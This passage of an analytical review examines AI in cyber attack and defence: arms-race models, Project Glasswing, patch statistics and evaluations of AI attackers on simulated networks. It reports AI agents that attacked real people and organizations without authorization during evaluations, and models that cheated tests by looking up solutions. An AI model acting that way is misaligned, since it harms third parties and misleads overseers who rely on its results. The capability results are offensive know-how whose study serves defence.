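The defender starts with a clear advantage at the margin but loses it when $d$ reaches about 0.56. The attacker causes only part of this loss. Even without erosion, $R$ would rise to 1 at $d = 1$, because each extra unit of defense achieves less than the one before.

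Bono calls $R$ a "local diagnostic". It describes the effect of the next unit at one point in the race, not who will win. In the example, $R$ rises from 0.5 with no defense to 2.3 with two units, yet the chance of a breach falls from 20% to 8%. The investments are also intensities of use, not sums of money, so if a unit of attack costs three times as much as a unit of defense, the defender gets more for each extra dollar even when $R$ is 2.3.

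$R$ is even less informative at an equilibrium. If both sides invest, the last unit must just pay for itself on each side. Let $B$ be the value of a breach to the attacker, $V$ its cost to the defender, and $c_a$ and $c_d$ the costs of a unit of attack and of defense. Then at equilibrium

$$R = \frac{c_a/B}{c_d/V}.$$

The erosion rate doesn't appear in this formula. If a unit of defense costs 3.9% of the loss from a breach, the example's equilibrium is close to 2 units of defense and 3 of attack. $R$ is then about 0.9, which is much better for the defender than the 2.3 in the one-time test. But the chance of a breach has risen from 8% to 21%.

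### When the race settles

Bono also asks whether two optimizing sides ever reach such an equilibrium. Each side moves gradually toward its best response to the other's current investment:

$$\frac{dd}{dt} = d^*(a) - d,\qquad \frac{da}{dt} = a^*(d) - a.$$

If there is only one equilibrium, both investments converge to it from any starting point. Neither can grow forever, because beyond some level it would cost more than a breach is worth. They can't cycle forever either, because any patch of nearby starting points keeps shrinking as the two sides adjust. The fraud filter in the first section did cycle, but there each side jumped between two options. Bono's result likewise requires small steps, since large ones can overshoot.

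A defender who invests late still reaches the same equilibrium, but suffers more breaches before getting there. The equilibrium may be a bad one. The race settles with both sides investing heavily if attackers can erode defenses quickly, though attackers may give up on AI altogether if they can do so only slowly.

The condition that there is only one equilibrium is important. Bono offers a proof for equilibria in which both sides invest, provided that attacks have diminishing returns and defenses don't erode too fast. The erosion in the example is allowed, while exponential erosion is not. But the proof puts the defender's response into the attacker's payoff and then finds the attacker's best choice. That describes an attacker who moves first and anticipates the response, whereas at the equilibrium in question each side takes the other's investment as given. The convergence result therefore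 holds if there is a single equilibrium, but the proof doesn't establish when there is one. (The example has only one, which one can check by solving it directly.)

### Sharing signals across attack surfaces

A company usually has many attack surfaces, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. In Bono's main case, analysts have a fixed capacity to process warning signals, so each of $N$ surfaces gets only $1/N$ of it. Let $\gamma$ be the share of the information from one surface that also helps to protect the others. Before either side invests, the ratio is

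$$R_0 = \frac{h'(0)\,N}{\delta(0)\,s\,\big(1+\gamma(N-1)\big)}.$$

With the example's numbers:

| Share of information that carries over | 1 surface | 10 surfaces | 100 surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| All | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Bono concludes that full sharing completely neutralizes the attacker's advantage from having more surfaces to attack, because the number of surfaces then has no effect on $R_0$. Even 10% sharing keeps $R_0$ below 5, no matter how many surfaces there are.

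Sharing helps a great deal, but a larger company still gives the attacker more chances because it has more surfaces. Suppose the defender invests 2 and the attacker has not yet responded. A company with one surface has an 8% chance of a breach. For a company with ten, the chance that at least one surface fails is 55% with full sharing and 85% with none.

The result depends on the assumption that capacity is fixed. If automated tools can process signals from new surfaces with few extra resources, each surface keeps its protection even without sharing. Bono also takes $\gamma$ as given and doesn't model the resources needed to raise it. Attackers may also respond to sharing by switching to simpler attacks that touch one surface and leave fewer signals to connect.

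Bono argues that sharing signals between organizations also matters, because some campaigns are visible only in data from many victims. Each organization that shares helps all the others but receives only part of the benefit, so organizations probably share too little. They may also spend too much on their own defenses, since some of that spending only diverts attacks to others. Both claims are plausible, but Bono reasons by analogy with the single-defender model and doesn't derive them.

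### When capabilities accumulate

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a gloomier conclusion about AI systems that can act on their own. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity. In the last chapter of their monograph, the attacker's capability grows at a steady rate $g$, and detection has to keep up with it. If $K$ is the yearly cost of matching today's capability and $r$ is the rate at which the defender discounts future costs, the total cost of detection is

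$$C = \frac{K}{r-g}.$$

The alternative is to remove the dangerous ability altogether, for instance by revoking the credential that lets an AI system make irreversible payments. The defender pays for this once, and no future attacker can use what no longer exists. With Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative numbers, where $K$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 10%:

| Yearly growth in attacker capability | Cost of detection | Cost of removal |
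|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 2 |
| 3.75% | 8 | 2 |
| 5% | 10 | 2 |
| 9% | 50 | 2 |

In this sense, Nagaraj and Lee find that the offense's advantage compounds against defenders who rely on detection. They also point out that spending on detection limits harm the defender can reverse, while spending on removal prevents harm it can't. But they overstate one result when they say that no finite budget is enough once growth passes 3.75%, which is the limit only for a budget of 8. By their own formula, a budget of 10 would cover 5% growth, and the cost becomes infinite only when growth reaches the discount rate.

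Many abilities are too useful to remove, so a second model covers partial prevention. Let $P$ be the defender's accumulated stock of hardening:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a\left(\mu e^{-\theta P} - \omega\right),\qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = \pi - \xi a.$$

The attacker's capability $a$ grows at rate $\mu$ and becomes obsolete at rate $\omega$, and the defender's hardening $P$ slows its growth with strength $\theta$. The defender adds hardening at rate $\pi$, while each unit of attacker capability undoes some of it at rate $\xi$ by opening new routes of attack. With Nagaraj and Lee's numbers, the two sides balance at $a = 0.6$ and $P = 1.61$, but this balance is unstable, as in Richardson's runaway case. If $P$ starts at 1.61 and $a$ at 0.5, the attacker's capability dwindles away. If $a$ starts at 0.7 instead, it grows without limit and the hardening eventually disappears.

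### Why the two models disagree

In Bono's model the race ends in the same place wherever it starts, whereas in Nagaraj and Lee's second model the starting point determines the outcome. The models differ most in what limits the attacker. Bono's attacker pays for every unit of AI and stops when another isn't worth the cost. In Nagaraj and Lee's, the attacker's capability grows at a rate that depends on hardening but not on cost or profit. Neither side optimizes in their second model, as they acknowledge, so it shares the main weakness of Richardson's. When they let the attacker choose its investment in a separate calculation, hardening both blocks attacks and makes capability less worth building.

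They also let the attacker's technology improve but not the defender's. Bono holds both sides' technology fixed, so the race settles only until one side's tools get better or cheaper. Changing the costs in the example shows how much this matters:

| Change in cost | Defender's investment | Attacker's investment | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 3.0 | 21% |
| Attacker's halves | 1.5 | 8.6 | 37% |
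| Defender's halves | 3.7 | 1.8 | 12% |
| Both halve | 5.4 | 10.2 | 29% |

If the attacker's costs keep falling and the defender's do not, each new equilibrium is worse for the defender than the last, which looks much like Nagaraj and Lee's compounding advantage. If both sides' costs fall together, the attacker still gains in this example, but other choices of $h$ and $\delta$ could give a Red Queen effect, in which both sides improve and their relative position stays the same. The two works therefore differ more on whose technology improves than on how a race unfolds.

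### Data that could test them

Neither work validates its model against the behavior of real attackers. The simulations in both check only the mathematics. Bono reports no fit to data, and Nagaraj and Lee describe their parameters as illustrative and uncalibrated.

To fit Bono's model, a researcher would have to separate the effect of stronger attacks from that of weaker defenses, which a single breach rate can't do. The researcher could instead measure four breach rates by running old and new attack tools against the same systems, with and without the AI defense. Without the defense, any rise in breaches from the old tools to the new ones measures $h$. The odds of a breach without the defense, divided by the odds with it, equal $1+\delta ds$, so comparing this ratio for the old and new tools measures the erosion of the defense. In the example, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.9. Repeating the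 test at several levels of attacker effort would show whether the erosion is slow enough to meet Bono's conditions. To predict the equilibrium, the researcher would also need to know both sides' costs and what a breach is worth to each, which is difficult because attackers don't publish their budgets.

Nagaraj and Lee's model needs measurements over time, most importantly of the growth rate of attackers' capability, which they call the binding unknown. The next most important measurement is how quickly new capability opens routes that earlier hardening didn't cover. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, hardening becomes ever cheaper relative to detection if new capability opens no such routes. If it opens some, the cost of hardening also rises without limit, and its advantage over detection stops growing. A researcher would also need to record how fast defenders' tools improve,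 which the model leaves out.

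## How long an advantage lasts: adaptation lags and AI in cybersecurity

When attackers and defenders take turns adapting to each other, the advantage passes back and forth. The value of a defense then depends on how long each side takes to adapt.

### The arithmetic of taking turns

Suppose attackers need a time $T_A$ to answer a new defense, and defenders then need a time $T_D$ to answer back. Defenders are ahead from the day they deploy the defense until attackers answer it, so over many rounds they lead for a share

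$$\frac{T_A}{T_A+T_D}$$

of the time. If they stop a share $s_1$ of attacks when ahead and $s_0$ when behind, the average share they stop is

$$s_0 + (s_1-s_0)\,\frac{T_A}{T_A+T_D}.$$

The table uses a defense that stops 80% of attacks when defenders are ahead and 20% when they are behind.

| Attackers' lag | Defenders' lag | Time defenders lead | Attacks stopped on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months | 25% | 35% |
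| 3 months | 4.5 months | 40% | 44% |
| 1 month | 9 months | 10% | 26% |
| 1 month | 3 months | 25% | 35% |

In the first row, a test run in the first three months would give 80%, although the long-run average is 35%. Halving the defenders' lag raises the average to 44%. Cutting both lags to a third leaves the original 80% and 35% unchanged, but defenders have to pay for a new defense every four months instead of every twelve.

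The formula assumes a steady flow of attacks, but attackers who know they are ahead will probably attack more. If they attack twice as often when ahead, the average in the first row falls from 35% to 29%.

### What a temporary lead is worth

A three-month lead can be worth buying even if attackers are certain to end it. If attacks would cost 100 a month with no defense, being ahead saves 60 a month compared with being behind, or 180 over the three months. The new defense pays for itself at any price below 180.

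A lead can be worth more if it falls when losses would be highest. Suppose a retailer would suffer 60% of its yearly losses between October and December. The defense prevents 56% of the year's losses if its three-month lead covers that period, but only 28% if the lead falls in a quieter quarter.

Defenders can also use a temporary lead to make lasting fixes. Suppose a new tool lets them find flaws that attackers can't find yet, and they fix a share $f$ of the remaining flaws each month. If attackers get an equally good tool after $W$ months, the share of those flaws that remain unfixed is $(1-f)^W$.

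| Share fixed each month | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 70% | 54% |
| 10% | 66% | 48% | 28% |
| 30% | 24% | 8% | 1% |

A defender who fixes 30% a month does better with a four-month window than one who fixes 10% a month does with a year.

### Giving defenders the model first

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic tried to create such a window. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year. Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders in a program called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it publicly.

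Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* web page calls this a "head start". The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 organizations, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

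Early access to a model gives defenders a head start only if attackers can't find the same flaws with tools they already have. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and complains that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. Mozilla's results are evidence against his view of Mythos. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'* (2026) reports that Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, after finding 22 in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. This isn't a controlled comparison, because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. But the increase is more impressive because Mozilla had presumably already fixed some of the easier flaws after the first search.

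The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability that April, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic's model was a real advance, but OpenAI was making similar progress, so the head start depended on companies restricting what the public could do with such models rather than on Anthropic having the only one.

### How long the window stays open

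Restrictions stop working once someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer can't monitor users or take the model back, and users can often remove its safeguards. The time between a leading closed model and an equally capable open-weight one is therefore a rough upper limit on how long restrictions work.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at 4 to 7 months for two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute had measured 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 separate cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it used fewer of them.

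If open-weight models lag Mythos Preview by 4 to 7 months, they would match it between August and November 2026. But AISI warns that its result does not predict whether they will match the jumps of April 2026. The Decoder reports that a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a new open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin. Kimi K3's developer had said it would release the weights at the end of July, less than four months after Mythos Preview, so this result fits either a short lag or a long one.

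Attackers might also get the capability sooner, by stealing a restricted model or bypassing the safeguards on a public one. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. Attackers would still need time to learn how to use the new models, so serious harm could start some time after the capability spreads.

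### Attackers first, defenders later?

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine expect AI to help attackers in the near term, because it reduces the time, expertise and effort needed for an attack. In the longer term, they think it may help defenders more, by letting them search for flaws, fix them and watch for intruders continuously instead of occasionally. Paul England, a co-author quoted in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, which carries the Academies' announcement, says the central task is to shorten the time between the two periods.

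Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update from May, similarly forecasts that AI will eventually make software much safer, but will bring new risks in an interim period when people find flaws quickly and fix them slowly. Garfinkel and Dafoe's bug-search model also suggests that the risks come first and the safer software later.

The forecast has no dates, and in its second half the Academies expect the advantage to shift only with investment and coordination. Nadya Bliss, another co-author, says that security will keep getting less attention than new capabilities unless incentives change. The Academies also say that restricting access to the best models may give defenders more time but can't replace building systems that withstand attack. The forecast is therefore hard to test, because a few more years of attacker advantage would not refute it.

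### Why defenders can't automate as freely

In September 2026, Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave a reason to doubt that defenders will keep up (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker's AI system gets a clear signal of success when an exploit works or a piece of malware "calls home", but defenders often get no such signal and have to work on live systems. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, while a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was supposed to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

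In terms of the lag formula, Chismon worries that AI will shorten $T_A$ more than $T_D$. If attackers' lag in the first example falls from three months to one while defenders' lag stays at nine, the average share of attacks stopped falls from 35% to 26%. Defenders would have to cut their lag to three months to bring the average back to 35%.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders* that attackers can't simply let an AI system run unsupervised either. It might scan the wrong target or leave evidence that leads to an arrest, whereas an engineer whose AI tool breaks the company network doesn't usually face prosecution. These risks constrain some attackers, but probably only weakly constrain those working from countries that won't prosecute them.

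Krell also suggests approving low-risk, reversible actions in advance, which is close to the NCSC's advice. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the agency recommends automating the least risky actions first, and these often involve advising a person instead of changing a system. But Chismon wants research into how to prove that actions that look low-risk really are low-risk.

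His argument applies least to companies that fix their own software before releasing it, because they can test a change without endangering a live system. Anthropic says customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own code.

### Organizations that don't keep up

A strong defense at the frontier does little for a company that never installs it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for companies that depend on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. They cite a UK government survey which found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication. (A company without a policy may still update quickly, for instance if its software updates itself.)

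Small companies have often escaped attack because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets. Suppose that an attack on a small company succeeds 10% of the time and brings in $5,000 when it does, so it is worth $500 on average. If the attack takes $800 of skilled labor, attackers leave the company alone however weak its defenses are. If AI cuts the cost to $200, the attack becomes profitable even though the company hasn't changed. Costs are already falling quickly. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

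Murphy and Stone also expect AI to help attackers develop exploits sooner, so slow companies will need to become faster than today's good ones. A patch shows attackers what was wrong with the old version. Suppose they need 30 days to turn that information into an attack. A company that installs patches within 14 days is safe, and one that takes 60 days is exposed for 30. If attackers need only two days, the first company is exposed for 12 days and the second for 58.

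Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) says that Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant found at least one operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack. When attackers began exploiting a flaw in some installations of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, the US government gave federal agencies three days to patch it, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

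The many patches that result from AI bug-hunting therefore help organizations that install them quickly and may harm those that don't. According to techUK's summary, *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, the NCSC's annual review of November 2026 also expects organizations with old technology and few resources to fall behind and attract more attacks. Even intruders linked to foreign states often got in through flaws that already had patches. The review's long-term solution is technology that prevents whole classes of flaw, as Rust does with memory errors, because slow organizations then have fewer patches to install.

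### More patches, but no matching rise in attacks

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in October 2026 and 1,093 in its main November release, compared with about 100 a month a year earlier. The company gives AI much of the credit, according to Krebs's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). By November 30, KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) had counted 5,552 Microsoft flaws for the year, 4.7 times the previous year's figure. But only 21 were marked as exploited, down from 23 the year before.

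The exploited share has therefore fallen from about 2% to 0.4%, but that doesn't show that defenders are winning, because a company can lower the share by fixing thousands of obscure flaws that no attacker would have used. The number of exploited flaws is more informative. That it stayed nearly constant could mean that fixes arrived before attackers found the flaws, or that attackers already had as many flaws as they could use. Some attacks also go unnoticed for a long time. Help Net Security reported that a suspected Chinese espionage group had been exploiting a flaw in VMware's vCenter software for more than two months before a fix came out in November.

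Records of attacks don't show a surge either. Martin wrote in September that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in patches. The NCSC helped with 337 incidents in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The NCSC's previous annual review covered 429 incidents, 204 of them nationally significant, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

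If the NCSC counted the same way both times, serious incidents fell by more than half. But seven of the latest twelve months came before Mythos Preview, so the figures are weak evidence of what such models will do. Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* reports that the agency's head, Richard Horne, still sees "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. But in the attacks the NCSC has seen, AI did not enable any new class of attack.

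### Did defenders use their head start?

The lag between closed and open-weight models is evidence that a window exists, but whether defenders used it has to be judged by what they fixed. Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity within six weeks of the launch. Mozilla fixed all 271 of the Firefox flaws, so at least one partner clearly used the window.

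Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic pointed out that many of the reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches. It expected many more patches soon.

They were slow to appear in its records. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's public ledger of these findings:

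| | September 8 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

The number of findings grew by almost 12,000 in two months, while the number of fixes grew by 15. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, calls this a "staggering failure". Fewer than one in a hundred findings had been fixed, but that rate is misleadingly low because Anthropic hadn't made most of the findings public. Maintainers had fixed about 3% of the public ones. The ledger also seems to miss some fixes, since VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed. Neither figure measures how many flaws the partners fixed in their own private code.

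Checking reports takes effort too. In October, Anthropic launched a scanner for open-source projects that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports for not describing real vulnerabilities.

Duplicate reports suggest that waiting is risky. VulnCheck attributes their rise to other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. According to Hackaday, the OpenSSH developers have also seen researchers independently find several flaws that AI tools had already identified, and they now plan to release fixes more often. If researchers can find the same flaws, attackers with similar tools probably can too.

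So far, attackers have exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. This could mean that the fixes came in time, or that attackers had little use for the flaws. To tell which, a researcher could check whether attackers are trying and failing to exploit the flaws on patched machines.

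## Tests of AI attackers on undefended targets

A test can also leave out the defender's response. Much of the evidence that AI systems can carry out long cyberattacks comes from simulated networks that nobody is guarding.

In the notation of the first section, these tests measure $L(d_0,a)$, where $d_0$ now stands for a defender who does nothing. A defender who only wants to reduce losses responds with some better choice $d^*$. Since doing nothing is always an option,

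$$L(d^*,a) \le L(d_0,a).$$

The result is therefore an upper bound on the damage from attack $a$ once a defender responds. But the bound covers only $a$, and real attackers may do better if the tester gave the AI system too little money or poor tools. Leaving out the defender can overstate the risk to a real network and using a weak attacker can understate it, so the actual risk could be higher or lower than the result.

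### The Last Ones

A cyber range is an isolated network that imitates a real one, so people or AI systems can practice attacks without harming anybody. It is a harder test than a capture-the-flag puzzle, which requires one skill at a time, because the attacker has to chain many steps across several machines.

AISI built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, and nine milestones record partial progress. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and, for May, from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

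| Model | Completed attacks | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview (May 2026) | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | 3 of 10 | – |

Ten runs are few. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

AISI notes that its range has no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the test gives the model network access at the start and doesn't penalize it for actions that would trigger security alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI planned to build ranges with monitoring and real-time response, but its blog listed no results from them by late October 2026.

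### What a live defender adds

A live defender watches records of network activity and investigates alerts. A defender who finds an intruder can disconnect the affected machines and change any stolen passwords. Decoys, such as fake servers, waste the intruder's time and reveal that someone is there.

How a defender responds can matter as much as whether it detects the attack. *BlueSTAR* (2026) compares two defenders that received the same warnings about the same attack. The warnings were too ambiguous to trigger the first defender's fixed rules, so it took no action and the attacker took all five protected files. The second defender used a language model to interpret the warnings and lost no files. In another experiment, the rule-based defender kept disconnecting the attacker, who returned within minutes each time because the stolen password still worked. The language-model defender changed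 the password after its record of earlier actions showed that disconnection hadn't worked.

Long attacks give a defender many chances. Suppose an attack has $n$ steps, the defender catches each one with probability $q$, and a single catch ends the attack. An attacker who succeeds with probability $S_0$ on an undefended network then succeeds with probability

$$S = S_0(1-q)^n.$$

With $S_0 = 60\%$ and 32 steps:

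| Chance of catching each step | Attacker's success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 2% | 31% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 2% |

If each step were an independent chance to catch the attacker, even a defender who misses 95% of the steps would stop most of these attacks. Real steps aren't independent, though, and an attacker who knows that someone is watching can choose steps that are harder to detect. The chance of detecting a step can also be close to zero. When AISI had AI agents probe a copy of its own research platform, one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity.

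An attacker with a 30% success rate has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. On an undefended range, a failed attempt uses only computing time, but on a real network it may also warn the defender.

### Ranges with and without a defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks with and without AI defenders. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two simulated networks for an hour at a time, trying to capture flags, which are pieces of data that prove how far an attacker got.

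| Defense | Flags lost, 6 machines | Flags lost, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| AI defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| AI defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One AI defender controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Defending one machine did little, because the attacker went through similar machines nearby, a form of displacement within a single network. Controlling every machine from one place worked completely. With Opus 4.6 as the defender, this cost $1.31 in AI fees on the larger network, compared with $63 for 30 separate defenders.

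The zeros are mostly due to the defenders locking the network down early. The central defender on the smaller network secured all six machines within three minutes, while the attacker had needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag without opposition. On the larger network, the defenders made every server unreachable. A company that did this might lose more from the interruption than from the attack, so a fair score would also count the time that legitimate users couldn't work.

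The researchers then used two more realistic ranges, where the defender got a 30-minute head start. On a simulated company network, an attack with no defender took just over 4 hours and compromised 11 of 13 machines. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker needed 12 hours and compromised 6, but still took control of the central system that manages the network's user accounts. The defender had changed the passwords but left its own monitoring system poorly protected. Using a smaller model as the defender made almost no difference, and the attacker again compromised 11 machines.

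The fall from 11 machines to 6 is weak evidence, because an earlier undefended session had also ended at 6, after some machines crashed. The longer time is stronger evidence, though it comes from a single run.

On the other range, a military scenario, the attacker compromised no machines when either model was defending. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues contrast this with the attacker's complete success when there was no defender, which took about 48 hours over several sessions. But one defended session lasted only 7 hours and the other under 5. A fairer comparison is with the first undefended session, in which the attacker compromised 3 of 15 machines in just over 4 hours. The smaller model put some of its protections in the wrong place, and the researchers credit most of its successful defense to security that was already there.

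Defense scores can also count failures that the defender did not cause. For the 30-machine network, the study reports a "defense success" of 33% when the attacker captured 20 flags, but the attacker also captured 20 with no defender. The score credits the defender for ten flags that the attacker never reached anyway. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly counts every failed action by the attacker as a success for the defense. Because attackers also fail on their own, the paper treats that measure as secondary and relies mainly on how often attackers reach their final goal.

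*CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can keep their access to a system after breaking in. Turning on built-in security controls cut success rates on the same 128 tasks by 13 to 30 percentage points, to between 5.5% and 13.3%. The agents often mistook a blocked action for an ordinary error and kept repeating it with small changes. A better attacker would try something else, so success rates may rise as agents improve.

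### Why the same tests can understate attackers

AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt at The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, and AISI expects a higher limit would help further. For shorter tasks, AISI set the limit at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest of these tasks on every attempt within that limit, and the sixth on every attempt without it.

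AISI also uses simple software to connect the model to its tools, and says that this lowers success rates. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much difference better software might make. In an earlier RAND study, people using 2025 chatbots almost never solved the harder security puzzles, even with eight hours. In 2026, Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands itself, solved each puzzle in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. The models had also improved, so the software accounts for only part of the difference.

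The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* reports that the design of the surrounding system also mattered more than the choice of model for defenders, when government teams used AI to look for flaws in code. Attackers who build a better system around a model may likewise get more from it than a tester with a standard setup.

A result also applies only to the version of the model tested. On The Last Ones, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 in the April test. That difference could easily be chance, but the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never completed it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 because they were looking at tests of an early version, which was much weaker than the one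 Anthropic gave to defenders.

Human attackers can also help a model when it gets stuck, which these tests of autonomous attacks don't allow.

Cheating also inflates some scores. AISI found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues threw out one run because the attacker had looked up published solutions. It had captured 19 of 27 flags, but they could verify only 14.

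### When models reached real systems

Some models acted against real targets during evaluations in 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test in which agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters to see what the models could do. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI compared the incident with one that OpenAI disclosed on July 21 and three that Anthropic disclosed on July 30. In Anthropic's cases, models had broken into real organizations.

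These incidents show that models can find and attack targets outside a simulation, even when nobody has asked them to. They are much weaker evidence about well-defended targets, because an agent with access to the whole internet needs only one weakly protected system, and basic methods may be enough to enter it. When the simulated company network described above was undefended, the attacker used no software flaws, only default or reused passwords and ordinary administrative tools. To estimate a success rate against well-defended systems, a researcher would also need to know how many of them the agents had tried and failed to enter.

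### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Tests that measure both attack and defense avoid some of these problems. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes contests in which AI systems have to do both. Models scored about 70% on security questions but succeeded only 20–40% of the time in multi-step contests against an opponent.

The largest example is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defense research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven finalist teams built systems that found and fixed flaws in real open-source software without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, in which the systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for AI models. The organizers had planted 63 flaws, mostly imitations of past ones.

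A system earned points for an input that triggered a flaw, and more points for a patch that fixed the flaw without breaking the program. Late submissions earned as little as half the points, and frequent errors reduced the score. The organizers tested each patch against the triggering inputs that all the teams had found, so a patch that blocked only its own team's input could fail. This resembles scoring a classifier by the best attack on each image.

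DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), compared with 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for them.

These figures allow a rough comparison of attack and defense. An attacker who had run the same seven systems on the same code would probably have found about the same 54 flaws. Eleven of them would still have been usable after the defenders had submitted all their patches, and more if some users were slow to install the patches. Counting only the 54 flaws found would make the technology look better for attackers than it is, while a count of the 43 patched would leave out the 11 that remained.

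DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task could be a triggering input, a patch, an assessment of a bug report or a bundle of related findings, so $152 is not the average cost of a fix. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. That figure includes the cost of searches that found nothing, and it is probably too high for a single defender because several systems often worked on the same flaw.

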